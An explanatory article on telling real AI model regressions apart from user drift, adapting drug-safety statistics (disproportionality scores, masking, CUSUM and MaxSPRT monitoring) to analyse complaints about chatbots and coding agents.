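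These votes give little support to the common suspicion that a rival's release makes an older model seem worse overnight. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived on the site, but fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo did.

At 1.71 points a month, rising standards would add about 0.6 points to the rejection rate in ten days. That could slowly damage a product's reputation, but it wouldn't double complaints in a week. The pace may be different now or among other users, since the data end in August 2024 and cover only people who enjoy comparing models.

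### Experiments on expectation

Other researchers have changed people's expectations on purpose. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them, although no AI was involved.

They recruited 369 people for their first experiment and analysed data from 255. People who believed the puzzles adapted to their errors had higher expectations of their own performance than people who were promised no help, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. The effects were small, with r = 0.24 before and 0.17 after (0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum). Both groups solved about 71% of the puzzles. A third group, who believed an AI was reading their stress through a webcam, showed no clear effect.

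The second experiment used data from 75 of 100 recruits, who each attempted puzzles with and without the supposed webcam AI. This time they rated their performance higher with it, both before (r = 0.64) and after (r = 0.45) the puzzles. They solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without.

A false rumour of decline would have to work by making people expect less. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told about half of 64 participants that an AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, but these participants still expected it to help them. The AI did not exist, and only 27 of the 64 fully believed that it did. When it was supposedly switched on, participants in both groups recognised letters about 7 milliseconds faster, and their accuracy was 90.1% instead of 89.4%. The 90 people in an online follow-up showed similar optimism, although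 those who had to prove they understood the warning no longer expected to get more answers right.

In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students use the same ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions, two of which presented it as an "AI" mouse. On a seven-point scale, the students expected to perform at about 5.6 with either "AI" version and 3.6 with the plain one. Their speed, accuracy and questionnaire ratings of workload and usability were no better with the "AI" versions. Yet in interviews, students described one of the "AI" versions as "smoother" and "faster". A forum post is more like an interview than a standard questionnaire, so expectations might affect complaints even where they don't affect ratings.

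In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people a choice between two chatbot models, one rated five stars and the other rated three stars but labeled as using less energy. Both were GPT-4o mini. Of the 365 participants, 173 saw the energy labels and entered the comparison. The 68 who chose the supposedly weaker model gave it a median satisfaction score of 5.33, against 6.00 from the 105 who chose the other (r = 0.26). They also rated its quality lower. But because participants chose their own model, the difference may have arisen because people who pick an energy-saving option are less enthusiastic about AI to begin with.

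None of these experiments involved telling people that a chatbot they used every day had just become worse. Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to rate the same saved answers and telling a random half that the answers came from a downgraded model.

### A convenient explanation

User drift is a convenient explanation for a company because it blames customers and requires no repair or refund. It also depends on usage records that outsiders can't check, and the two large usage studies come from the companies that sell the products. Nolan reported that Anthropic first responded to the March 2026 complaints by largely blaming users. The company later found three faults of its own.

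The explanation is open to testing, however, because each kind of drift predicts something that a general fall in quality would not.

| Suspected drift | What should happen if the product is unchanged |
|---|---|
| Harder tasks | Success holds steady on tasks of the same kind and difficulty |
| Longer sessions | Short sessions go as well as before, and long ones no worse than they used to |
| New users | Long-standing users doing the same work see no decline |
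| Higher expectations | People judge old, saved answers more harshly too |

All four also predict no decline in scores when someone repeats identical tasks and grades them by a fixed standard. A company that blames its users should be able to show at least one of these results, and a clear drop in scores on the same tasks would be strong evidence against that explanation.

A change in the mix of users should usually begin gradually, but timing doesn't reliably distinguish it from a real fault. Opening Codex to people on free plans could have changed its mix of users within days. Real faults can also grow slowly, as Claude's routing error did in August 2025.

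Rising expectations should affect many products at once, so a company can also check whether other models show the same decline. Of the 18 fixed models with the most usable votes on Chatbot Arena, 17 appeared to get worse. When the researchers subtracted the monthly changes they had measured on other models, the average rise in "both are bad" votes shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. If one model had developed a fault of its own, most of its extra rejections would have remained after the subtraction.

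## Comparing complaints across versions and symptoms

An investigator without usage records can still compare complaints with one another. If one build of a coding agent has a memory bug, forgetfulness should make up a larger share of complaints about that build than of complaints about other builds. Drug regulators look for such imbalances with disproportionality analysis, which doesn't require them to know how many people take a drug. The calculation is simple, and most of the work is sorting thousands of messages into categories beforehand.

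### Filtering the text

Many feedback messages don't report a fault. *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers all 50,378,766 feedback messages that users sent in one year about six services of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app. The researchers read 10,000 of them and found that 4,450 were unrelated to any fault. One user asked how much money could be transferred per day, another wanted a yawning emoji, and a third was bored and hoped to chat with strangers.

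Since nobody could read all 50 million messages, the team trained a classifier on examples of relevant and irrelevant ones. In a test on messages it had not seen, 91.29% of those it marked as relevant were relevant, and it found 86.28% of all the relevant ones. Across the whole year's messages, it marked 66.54% of those about the main WeChat app as relevant, but only 10.94% of those about WeChat-Work, the workplace version.

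The true figure for WeChat-Work is probably even lower. The test results imply that the classifier wrongly accepted about 8% of irrelevant messages. These errors had little effect in the test, where half of the messages were relevant, but they matter much more when nearly all messages are irrelevant. If the error rates were the same for WeChat-Work, only about 3.5% of its messages reported a fault, and nearly three-quarters of those marked as relevant were marked wrongly. An AI company would therefore need to check such a filter separately on messages from its feedback button, bug tracker and forum.

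The feedback form also affects what people send. The main WeChat app makes users choose a category in several steps before they can write anything, and Jiang and colleagues think this puts off people with nothing to report. Redesigning the form could change the mix of complaints even if the model stayed the same.

The number of messages about a fault was only a rough guide to its severity. The team sorted 509 faults from the company's fault tracker into five levels of severity. More serious faults generally drew more messages, but one fault in the second most serious group drew 15 messages, while one in the least serious group drew 10,500. All 509 faults had at least one user report, so the comparison leaves out any serious fault that nobody reported.

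Tone and length were also little help in identifying severe faults. For WeChat-Work, 31.7% of negative messages and 32.5% of positive ones seemed to describe a severe fault. Negative messages were clearly more likely than positive ones to do so only for WeChat's games. Length didn't predict severity consistently, even though the test favored long messages by counting a fault as severe only if the message explained when the problem occurred. An investigator who read only the angriest or longest complaints would miss many of the useful ones.

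The mix of topics hardly changed across eight versions of each service, which suggests that a filter trained on old messages can keep working on new ones. However, the comparison covered the overall mix of topics, which a new fault in 1% of messages might barely change.

### Sorting complaints into symptoms

The remaining complaints need symptom codes. "It keeps asking for a file I already gave it" and "it lost the plan after ten minutes" could both go under "forgets earlier steps", although they have almost no words in common. A search for fixed phrases would probably miss one of them.

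That weakness affected WEB-RADR, a well-known project on drug safety that advised against relying on social media for broad statistical screening. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* points out that the project found side effects mainly by matching strings of text, which was a basic method even then. Its poor results may therefore be partly due to the software rather than the posts.

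Codes can also be too narrow or too broad. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a code that was too narrow, from VigiBase, the WHO's global database. Tisagenlecleucel, a cancer treatment that can weaken the immune system, had 3 reports of "respiratory tract infection" when about 2 were expected. Adding related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis gave 109 reports against 83 expected, enough to stand out.

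For the drug efalizumab, counting only the broad term would have missed a possible side effect. VigiBase had 1 report of "neuropathy peripheral", a general name for nerve damage, when 9 were expected, but it had 10 reports of one specific form, demyelinating polyneuropathy, when 2 were expected. Until there is a standard vocabulary for the symptoms of AI models, investigators can count complaints at several levels of detail and see whether the result depends on the level.

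Analysts also need to remove copied complaints before counting. VigiBase had 886 reports of anhedonia, a loss of pleasure, in people taking the cancer drug docetaxel, against 101 expected. Of these reports, 95% listed the same seven problems, a combination that occurs only six other times in the database. Fusaroli and colleagues think a lawsuit probably produced these reports. After they removed every report with that combination, 67 anhedonia reports remained, against 97 expected. A complaint template that spreads through a forum could distort counts of complaints about AI models in the same way.

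### The two-by-two table

Suppose an investigator has 10,000 labeled complaints about a coding agent. Of these, 1,000 are about build X and 300 are labeled "forgets earlier steps", including 90 about build X.

| | Forgets earlier steps | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build X | 90 (a) | 910 (b) | 1,000 |
| Other builds | 210 (c) | 8,790 (d) | 9,000 |
| All builds | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

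The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the symptom's share of complaints about build X with its share of complaints about the other builds:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 9% ÷ 2.33% = 3.86

Studies don't all calculate this ratio in the same direction. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) starts from the symptom instead. In this example, its formula would divide build X's share of the forgetfulness complaints (30%) by build X's share of all other complaints (9.4%), which gives 3.20.

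The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is the same in either direction. It uses odds, meaning the number of forgetfulness complaints for each complaint of any other kind:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (90 / 910) ÷ (210 / 8,790) = 4.14

The information component (IC) compares the observed number of complaints with the number expected if build and symptom were unrelated. Forgetfulness accounts for 3% of all complaints, so the 1,000 complaints about build X should include about 30 of them. The usual version adds half a complaint to both numbers, which makes little difference here:

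IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(90.5 / 30.5) = 1.57

An IC of 0 means that the observed number matches the expected one, and each further point means twice as many complaints.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), a score developed by the statistician William DuMouchel, also starts from observed and expected counts. It then adjusts their ratio using all the other product-problem pairs in the database, so the four numbers in this table aren't enough to calculate it.

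*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists the thresholds below as common ones. The intervals show the range of plausible values given random variation, and chi-square measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected by chance.

| Score | Common threshold | Build X |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 3.86, with chi-square of about 135 |
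| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 reports | 4.14 (3.20 to 5.35) |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | 1.57 (about 1.26 to 1.85) |
| EBGM | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 | Needs the rest of the database |

Build X easily passes the first three. If it were a drug, a reviewer would next read the 90 reports, because a high score alone isn't a signal.

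### Why small counts need shrinking

Very small expected numbers can produce absurdly high ratios. Tan and colleagues give the example of a drug and side effect with one report when 0.01 were expected. The ratio is 100, but the single report might be a coincidence or a coding error.

Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from an assumption, called a prior, about how large such ratios usually are. The prior in Tan and colleagues' example in effect adds 0.5 to both numbers, so the ratio becomes 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.94. For build X, the same prior reduces the ratio only from 3 to 2.97, because half a complaint is negligible next to 90.

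The two results are now almost equal, although the evidence for build X is far stronger. With this prior, the interval of plausible values for the true ratio is 0.2 to 9.2 for the single report and 2.4 to 3.6 for build X. This is why the IC and EBGM thresholds apply to the lower end of the interval.

DuMouchel's method estimates the prior from the database instead of fixing it in advance. It assumes that most pairs have ratios near 1 and that a smaller group has higher ones, then finds the size and spread of both groups that best fit all the counts. Tan and colleagues warn that this works less well when the table has unusually many zeros. A table of AI complaints could easily have that problem, since many builds last only days and receive no complaints of most kinds.

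### When a build gets worse at everything

Disproportionality analysis can't detect a build that has become worse in every respect, because it compares shares of complaints. If every kind of complaint about build X doubles, the build has 2,000 complaints, 180 of them about forgetfulness. The share is still 9%, so the PRR is still 3.86, and any symptom with a ratio of 1 stays at 1.

The same property protects against false alarms when a product gains users. If build X had twice as many users and the same failure rate, complaints would also double, and the ratios would again stay the same. *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* explains that drug researchers developed the method because they usually don't know how many people use a product. An investigator needs exposure data to tell a general decline from growth in use.

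A PRR of 3.86 also doesn't mean that users of build X are 3.86 times as likely to have the problem. If build X handled one million sessions and the other builds three million, forgetfulness complaints would come to 90 per million sessions on build X and 70 per million on the others, a ratio of only 1.29. The PRR is higher because the other builds drew three times as many complaints per session overall, so forgetfulness was a smaller share of their total.

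Comparing complaints across versions won't reveal a fault that affects every version equally. For example, if a compiler bug on the servers corrupts answers regardless of which version people have installed, no version will stand out in the complaints.

### When one complaint hides another

Many complaints about one problem can hide another problem. Drug researchers call this masking. Suppose 2,000 more users of build X complain about reaching their usage limits too soon. Forgetfulness then falls from 9% to 3% of the build's complaints, and its PRR drops from 3.86 to 1.29, below the usual threshold. The Claude Code memory bug probably caused both forgetfulness and early usage limits, so complaints about one effect of a bug could hide another.

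A flood of complaints about another build can have the same effect. Suppose instead that an older build with its own memory bug had drawn 1,000 extra complaints about forgetfulness. Forgetfulness would then make up 12.1% of complaints about the other builds, and build X, at 9%, would look better than average.

This has delayed the detection of drug signals. Cholesterol-lowering statins are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle, and account for 43% of VigiBase's reports of it. Fusaroli and colleagues looked for a signal of rhabdomyolysis with the antidepressant venlafaxine. With all reports included, the signal did not appear until 2010. When they removed the statin reports, it appeared by 2003, with 14 reports against 6 expected.

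Masking can also make harmless products look protective. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a study of reports of bone death, calculated the ROR for 34 negative-control drugs, which should score about 1. Their median score was 0.16. Removing reports about two groups of drugs that accounted for 58% of all cases raised it to 0.38. An AI build may likewise score low only because another build was very bad.

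The COVID-19 vaccines caused the largest recent surge in reports. In *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023) found that reports solely about these vaccines made up 49.2% of VigiBase's intake in 2021. Such reports were only 4.6% of all those collected through 2021 in the three databases they studied. Yet including them reduced the number of drugs that passed the PRR thresholds for headache from 387 to 221.

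A flood of reports about one product can strengthen or weaken the signals for others. Micallef, Dogné and colleagues (2023), in *An exploratory study of the impact of COVID-19 vaccine spontaneous reporting*, recalculated the scores of 52 signals in EudraVigilance, the European database, without the vaccine reports. The vaccine reports had strengthened 35 signals and weakened 15. A flood of reports strengthens a signal when few of them mention the problem, because the problem then makes up a smaller share of the comparison group. Most of these changes didn't matter in practice, since the vaccine reports had pushed only five signals below the threshold and wrongly raised one above it.

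Severe masking seems to be rare in large drug databases. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, examined almost 50,000 pairs of drug and side effect and judged masking to be important in 0.003% of those in EudraVigilance. But removing the strongest masking products revealed 974 pairs that had been below the threshold, including some real side effects. Even weak masking can hide a pair that is near the threshold.

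AI complaints are probably more vulnerable, because a company may compare only five builds where a regulator compares thousands of drugs. The newest build often accounts for most of the use and most of the complaints. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate made up 51.3% of the reports in the comparison. At that share, its ratio of observed to expected reports for a side effect can't exceed 1.95, even if every report of that side effect concerns methylphenidate, so it can't reach a threshold of 2. The PRR and ROR have no such ceiling, because they leave the product under study out of the comparison group.

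An investigator can test for masking by removing the most common complaint, or the build with the most complaints, and recalculating. The ADHD study used a similar check, comparing methylphenidate with all drugs in children's reports, and methylphenidate still showed no strong signal.

### False alarms

Publicity about a single symptom can produce a high PRR for a build that has not regressed. Suppose build Y has 1,000 complaints, of which 23 are about forgetfulness, the normal share. A viral post about its poor memory then brings in 60 more. Forgetfulness now makes up 7.8% of its complaints, compared with 2.33% for the other builds, so the PRR is about 3.4. This effect is called notoriety bias, and a real memory bug could produce the same two-by-two table.

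Vague codes cause a different problem by mixing a specific symptom with unrelated complaints. Suppose coders had applied "dumber" to all the forgetfulness complaints in the original example and to 40% of the rest. The code would then cover 45% of complaints about build X and 41% of those about other builds, a PRR of 1.1, so the memory problem would barely show in the comparison. Even if "dumber" did stand out on some build, a routing error, a shorter thinking time, harder tasks or a rumour could explain it equally well.

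Differences between users can also create an imbalance. VigiBase has 167 reports of stroke caused by a blocked artery in people taking insulin, against 114 expected. But diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke. When Fusaroli and colleagues compared only reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, they found 81 against 166 expected. If programmers with very long sessions prefer build X, complaints about forgetfulness could be unusually common on that build even without a bug. The investigator should then compare only long sessions across builds.

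Comparing subgroups separately can also reveal a problem that is not clear in the overall figure. Finasteride, which doctors prescribe mostly to men, had 59 reports of breast cancer against 47 expected, which was not a clear excess. Among men alone, there were 47 reports against about 1 expected. Similarly, an AI fault that affects only one language might not be noticeable in a worldwide total.

But a badly chosen comparison group can hide a real problem. The cancer drug pembrolizumab is known to damage the heart, and VigiBase has 359 reports of heart failure with it, against 152 expected. When only serious reports are counted, there are 261, fewer than the 291 expected. Reports about cancer patients often count as serious whatever the side effect, while many reports about other drugs are mild and get removed. Heart failure then makes up a larger share of the remaining reports about other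 drugs, which raises the expected count. Keeping only the AI complaints that engineers had rated as severe could cause the same error.

Making many comparisons also produces false alarms by chance. With 50 builds and 40 symptoms, there are 2,000 pairs. Even if none of them had a real link, the lower end of the 95% interval would be above 1 for about 2.5% of them, or 50 pairs. Tan and colleagues review methods that limit the share of false alarms across the whole table, which the simple PRR and ROR don't do.

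### How well the scores find known side effects

Researchers test these scores on reference sets, which are lists of drug and side-effect pairs that experts have classified as real or not. In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (2021), Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues used 165 real and 234 false pairs with more than 21 million VigiBase reports. The side effects were liver injury, kidney injury, heart attack and bleeding in the gut.

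| Analysis, using the ROR | Real pairs missed | False pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All reports in which the drug was a suspect | 35.7% | 7.3% |
| US reports only | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| Compared only with drugs of the same therapeutic class | 52.1% | 16.6% |
| First five years after approval | 60% | 3.4% |
| Also counting drugs the patient took that nobody suspected | 24.2% | 37.6% |

The IC did about as well as the ROR on the full set of suspect reports, missing 36.4% of real pairs and flagging 6.8% of false ones. Sensitivity, the share of real pairs found, was about 64% for both. The choice of score mattered much less than the choice of reports. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* says that PROTECT, a European research project, similarly concluded that organisations could choose a score largely for ease of use. They could then set the threshold according to how early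 they wanted a warning and how many warnings they had the capacity to check.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, most flags can be wrong if real regressions are rare. In the reference set, 41% of the pairs were real. If only 1% of 10,000 pairs were real, the same analysis would flag about 64 real ones and 720 false ones, so about 8% of the flags would be correct. A company that tests every symptom on every build should expect results closer to the 1% case.

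Khouri and colleagues ran seven versions of the analysis and found that almost 60% of the pairs passed the threshold in some versions and failed in others. Someone who wanted a particular answer could often get it by choosing the right version. Real pairs also tended to pass in more versions than false ones, with the median real pair passing in five of the seven and the median false pair in none. An AI investigator could likewise choose a set of reasonable analyses in advance and report all of them.

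These tests may not show how early the scores would have detected a new problem. Khouri and colleagues used reports up to the end of 2019, including many written after the side effects were well known. People report known side effects differently from unsuspected ones, and *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* warns that good results on known side effects may not carry over to unsuspected ones. A fair test would use only reports made before regulators confirmed each side effect.

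Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, compiled the dates needed for such a test. They used a language model to extract side effects from successive versions of the official product information for 1,479 medicines, then checked the results for the latest versions by hand. The set has 110,823 pairs of a medicine and a side effect, of which 28,289 were added to the product information after the medicine went on sale. The dates are slightly late, because regulators detect a problem some months before they change the text. Kefala and colleagues haven't yet reported how any score performs on the set, including its sensitivity or false alarms.

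No comparable set exists for AI faults. Even with one, a score would not reflect how informative each complaint is. VigiBase has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight with the asthma drug montelukast, fewer than the 37 expected. Yet the WHO's monitoring centre identified a signal in 2009 from 16 detailed cases, including two in which the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they took it again. In AI, a single complaint with a saved session that engineers can rerun may be more useful than a hundred complaints coded as "forgets earlier steps".

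### Which comparisons suit AI products

The most useful comparisons for AI are between groups of similar users who received the same product in slightly different ways, especially on different hardware. Suppose a load balancer assigns users at random to two equally large groups of servers, and 1,200 users complain. If the servers are equally good, each group should account for about 600 complaints, and its count would fall between 566 and 634 about 95% of the time. A split of 700 to 500 would be strong evidence that something was wrong with one group of servers.

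This comparison needs no symptom codes, and it can detect servers that have become worse at everything. Users don't know which server answered them, so a viral post should affect both groups alike. However, the assignment of users to servers must be close to random. In August 2025, some of Anthropic's servers were meant for very long requests, and their users would have had different complaints even without a bug. Investigators should also count each user once, because when routing keeps a person on the same server, that person can file many complaints about it.

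| Comparison | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cluster | A fault in the serving stack | Some servers may get different kinds of request | The company running the servers |
| Build | A fault in one release | Heavy users may install updates first | The maker, and outsiders when users give a version number |
| Region | A fault in one data centre or language | Tasks, languages and news coverage differ | The maker, and outsiders when users give a location |
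| Platform | Whether the fault is in the model or in the software around it | Each platform has different customers | The maker and cloud companies, and outsiders when users name the platform |

A maker can greatly strengthen the build comparison by giving a new release to a random share of users first, so that differences in who updates don't skew it. Regions are harder to compare fairly, so it is often best to compare each region with its own past, which requires methods for tracking complaint rates over time.

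Makers can calculate complaints per session for each of these groups, so they need disproportionality scores mainly to see which symptoms account for a difference between groups. This works only if each complaint records the machine and build that produced the answer.

Outsiders have to rely on proportions, and they lack the hardware labels needed for the best comparison. Comparing platforms is probably their most practical option, because some users mention whether they use an app, a coding agent or the API. In early April 2026, for example, an outsider could have compared complaints about Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with complaints about the same model in the API. Forgetfulness should have made up a larger share of the Claude Code complaints, because the memory bug didn't affect the API. That difference would have pointed to the harness about two weeks before Anthropic published its explanation.

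## Detecting a change in the complaint rate over time

When a build becomes worse at everything, complaints per session will rise above their usual rate, even though comparing shares of complaints can't reveal the problem. To detect the rise, a company needs a session count, a baseline from the product's own past, and a rule for deciding when an increase is too large to be chance.

### Expected complaints and chance variation

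The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) gives customer complaints as a typical use. The expected count for day t is:

μₜ = r × Eₜ

Here r is the normal number of complaints per session and Eₜ is the number of sessions that day. If users normally send 100 complaints per million sessions, a day with 1.2 million sessions should bring 120. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so when the company expects 100 complaints, the standard deviation is 10 and about 95% of days should bring between 80 and 120.

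Suppose that a fault makes a session ten times as likely to draw a complaint. If the fault affects a share s of sessions, the expected count rises from 100 to 100 × (1 + 9s). The two shares below resemble those at the start and the peak of Claude's misrouting in 2025. The baseline of 100 and the factor of ten are assumptions, because Anthropic published neither.

- A fault in 0.8% of sessions raises the average from 100 to about 107 a day, well within normal variation.
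- A fault in 16% of sessions raises it to 244, which is 14 standard deviations above normal.

A simple rule is to raise an alarm on any day with more than 130 complaints. This would give a false alarm about once in 580 days and catch the larger fault on its first day. The smaller fault would take about 70 days to detect on average, because a long run of slightly high counts doesn't trigger an alarm.

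### Why daily checks produce false alarms

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is meant for a single look at the data. If a company applies it to each day's complaints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90 days. A stricter test only delays the problem. At 0.1% a day, the chance is still about 31% after a year and keeps rising towards 100%.

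False alarms build up more slowly if you test the running total instead of each day's count, because each total includes the earlier days. But if the testing has no end date, a false alarm will eventually occur.

Sequential methods use alarm limits that account for repeated checks of the data. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), a paper on monitoring hospitals, describes two common ways to set these limits. One is to choose the average time between false alarms, such as five years. The other is to cap the chance of any false alarm over a fixed period.

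### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from day to day:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k), where yₜ = (xₜ − μₜ) / √μₜ

Here xₜ is the day's count, and yₜ is its distance from the expected count in standard deviations. The chart subtracts an allowance, k, each day so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate, and the sum, C, never falls below zero. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit, h.

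*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, advises setting k to half the increase one wants to detect quickly. For an increase of one standard deviation, it uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. With 100 expected complaints a day, this means subtracting 105 from each day's count, adding the result to the running sum, and raising an alarm when the sum passes 50. The counts below are invented.

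| Day | Complaints | Minus 105 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 109 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 121 | 16 | 27 |
| 5 | 103 | −2 | 25 |
| 6 | 118 | 13 | 38 |
| 7 | 111 | 6 | 44 |
| 8 | 114 | 9 | 53 (alarm) |

None of these days comes near 130, so the simple rule would have missed the increase.

With these settings, a chart set to detect both increases and decreases gives a false alarm once every 465 days on average. A chart set to detect only increases gives one about every 930 days. A real increase of half a standard deviation takes an average of 38 days to detect, and an increase of one standard deviation takes 10.4 days.

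When the fault affects 0.8% of sessions, it raises complaints by 0.72 standard deviations, and the chart takes about 18 days on average to detect the increase. Claude's misrouting ran for 24 days before it grew sharply, so under these assumptions the alarm would typically have come about a week before the sharp growth, though chance could easily have delayed it. Adjusting k and h to suit the 0.72-standard-deviation increase would shorten detection by only about a day. When the fault affects 16% of sessions, it adds about 139 to the sum on the first day, so the chart detects it immediately.

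A company can make the chart more sensitive after a repair or a release by starting the sum at half the limit instead of zero. This cuts the time to detect an increase of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.35 days, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 days. But a coding agent may get a new version nearly every day, and a chart restarted with each version would never accumulate enough evidence of a small fault. The company therefore also needs a chart that runs across versions.

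### The test used for vaccines

Vaccine researchers often use the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). It replaced an older test in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that monitors the health records of millions of people. The older test compared two possibilities, such as no increase in risk and a doubling.

Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, explains why this caused trouble. If a vaccine raised a risk by 20%, a test for a 20% increase would indicate a problem, but a test for a doubling would indicate that the vaccine was safe. The smaller fault would cause the same trouble for a complaint monitor. Its 107 complaints a day are much closer to 100 than to 200, so in a test for a doubling they would count as evidence that nothing was wrong.

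MaxSPRT instead uses whatever increase fits the data best. It compares how likely the observed total would be with that increase and without any:

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c / μ)

Here c is the number of complaints since monitoring began, μ is the number expected, and LLR is the log-likelihood ratio. The LLR counts as zero if c is no higher than μ. The test works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole period, usually 5%.
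2. Choose when to stop, measured in expected complaints. For ten days at 100 a day, this is 1,000.
3. Find the critical value for those choices.
4. Calculate the LLR at each look. Signal if it reaches the critical value, and otherwise continue until the end of the period.

*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives a critical value of 4.32 for the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) in this case. An ordinary test run only once would need an LLR of about 1.35. On the tenth day, the single test would therefore signal at about 1,053 complaints, whereas MaxSPRT would need 1,095 because it tests throughout the ten days.

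The smaller fault would produce about 1,072 complaints by then, so MaxSPRT would probably miss it. If complaints ran at exactly 107.2 a day, the LLR would not reach 4.32 until day 18. The larger fault gives an LLR of about 74 on the first day, and a company that recalculated the LLR after every complaint could detect it within hours. In Kulldorff and Silva's calculations for a period of 200 expected events, detecting a doubling takes 9.6 expected events on average, or a little over two hours at the expected complaint rate.

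Checking that often means a single early complaint could trigger an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva found that it is usually better to require at least three to six events before an alarm. When the event rate had truly doubled and the monitoring period was 20 expected events long, a minimum of three raised the chance of detection from 92.1% to 93.6% and slightly shortened the average time to detection. Ruling out alarms based on one or two events allows a lower critical value for the rest of the period.

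MaxSPRT suits a new release, where any fault is likely to be present from the start. It works less well for a fault that begins later, because the normal days before it dilute the total. If the smaller fault began after 60 normal days, MaxSPRT would take about six weeks to detect it. CUSUM would still take about 18 days, since its sum stays near zero while complaints are normal.

The test has a good record in medicine. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial on the records of about eight million insured people. MaxSPRT found the known risks of four of five drugs and gave no signal for two negative control drugs. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, weekly monitoring showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with separate injections. Later analyses confirmed this, and US officials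 changed their advice.

But those systems use medical records, which include people who never reported anything. In *Framework for Implementation of Poisson MaxSPRT Technique with Variations for Vaccine Safety*, Samiullah, Buttery and colleagues apply the test to voluntary reports from the Australian state of Victoria, without knowing how many doses people received. They estimate exposure partly from the reported times between vaccination and reaction, so extra reports tend to raise the expected number too, which can hide a real increase.

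Samiullah and colleagues demonstrate the test on data altered to produce a signal, with 301 reports of abdominal pain against 247.8 expected. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is 5.34, above the critical value of 4.11. This means the excess would be unlikely if the reporting rate had stayed the same. They interpret the result as a 98% likelihood that the vaccine is causing the pain, but the test can't support that conclusion, because publicity could also have changed the reporting rate.

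### When the assumptions fail

All the false-alarm rates so far assume that complaints are independent and the baseline is correct. The table shows roughly how the CUSUM with a daily subtraction of 105 and a limit of 50 behaves when these assumptions fail but the product hasn't changed.

| Situation | Example | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 100 complaints a day on average | One in 930 days |
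| Baseline slightly too low | The true average is 103 | One in 100 days |
| Extra variation | The standard deviation is 20 instead of 10 | One in 27 days |
| Weekly pattern | 120 on weekdays, 50 on Saturdays and Sundays | Nearly every week |
| Launch, with no correction for use | Sessions and complaints double | On the first day |

A baseline averaged over ten quiet days will be at least three complaints too low about one time in six. A longer period reduces this error but may include an older version of the product or an undetected fault.

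Real complaint counts also vary more than a Poisson model predicts, because outages, news and changes in users' work affect many people at once. If the standard deviation doubles, a company can double the chart's allowance and limit to match. That restores the interval of 930 days between false alarms, but the smaller fault then takes about 74 days to detect instead of 18. The larger fault would still usually trigger an alarm on its first day.

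Dividing complaints by sessions removes much of the effect of weekends and launches. The rate can still shift if weekday users do harder work or a launch attracts people who complain more readily, so the company may need a separate baseline for each day of the week and a temporary adjustment after launches.

Gradual trends can also mislead. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested its first system on old data, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement. Davis attributes this to a rise in recorded seizures over time, probably because the health plans had improved their data collection. The expected result appeared only after the researchers corrected for the trend.

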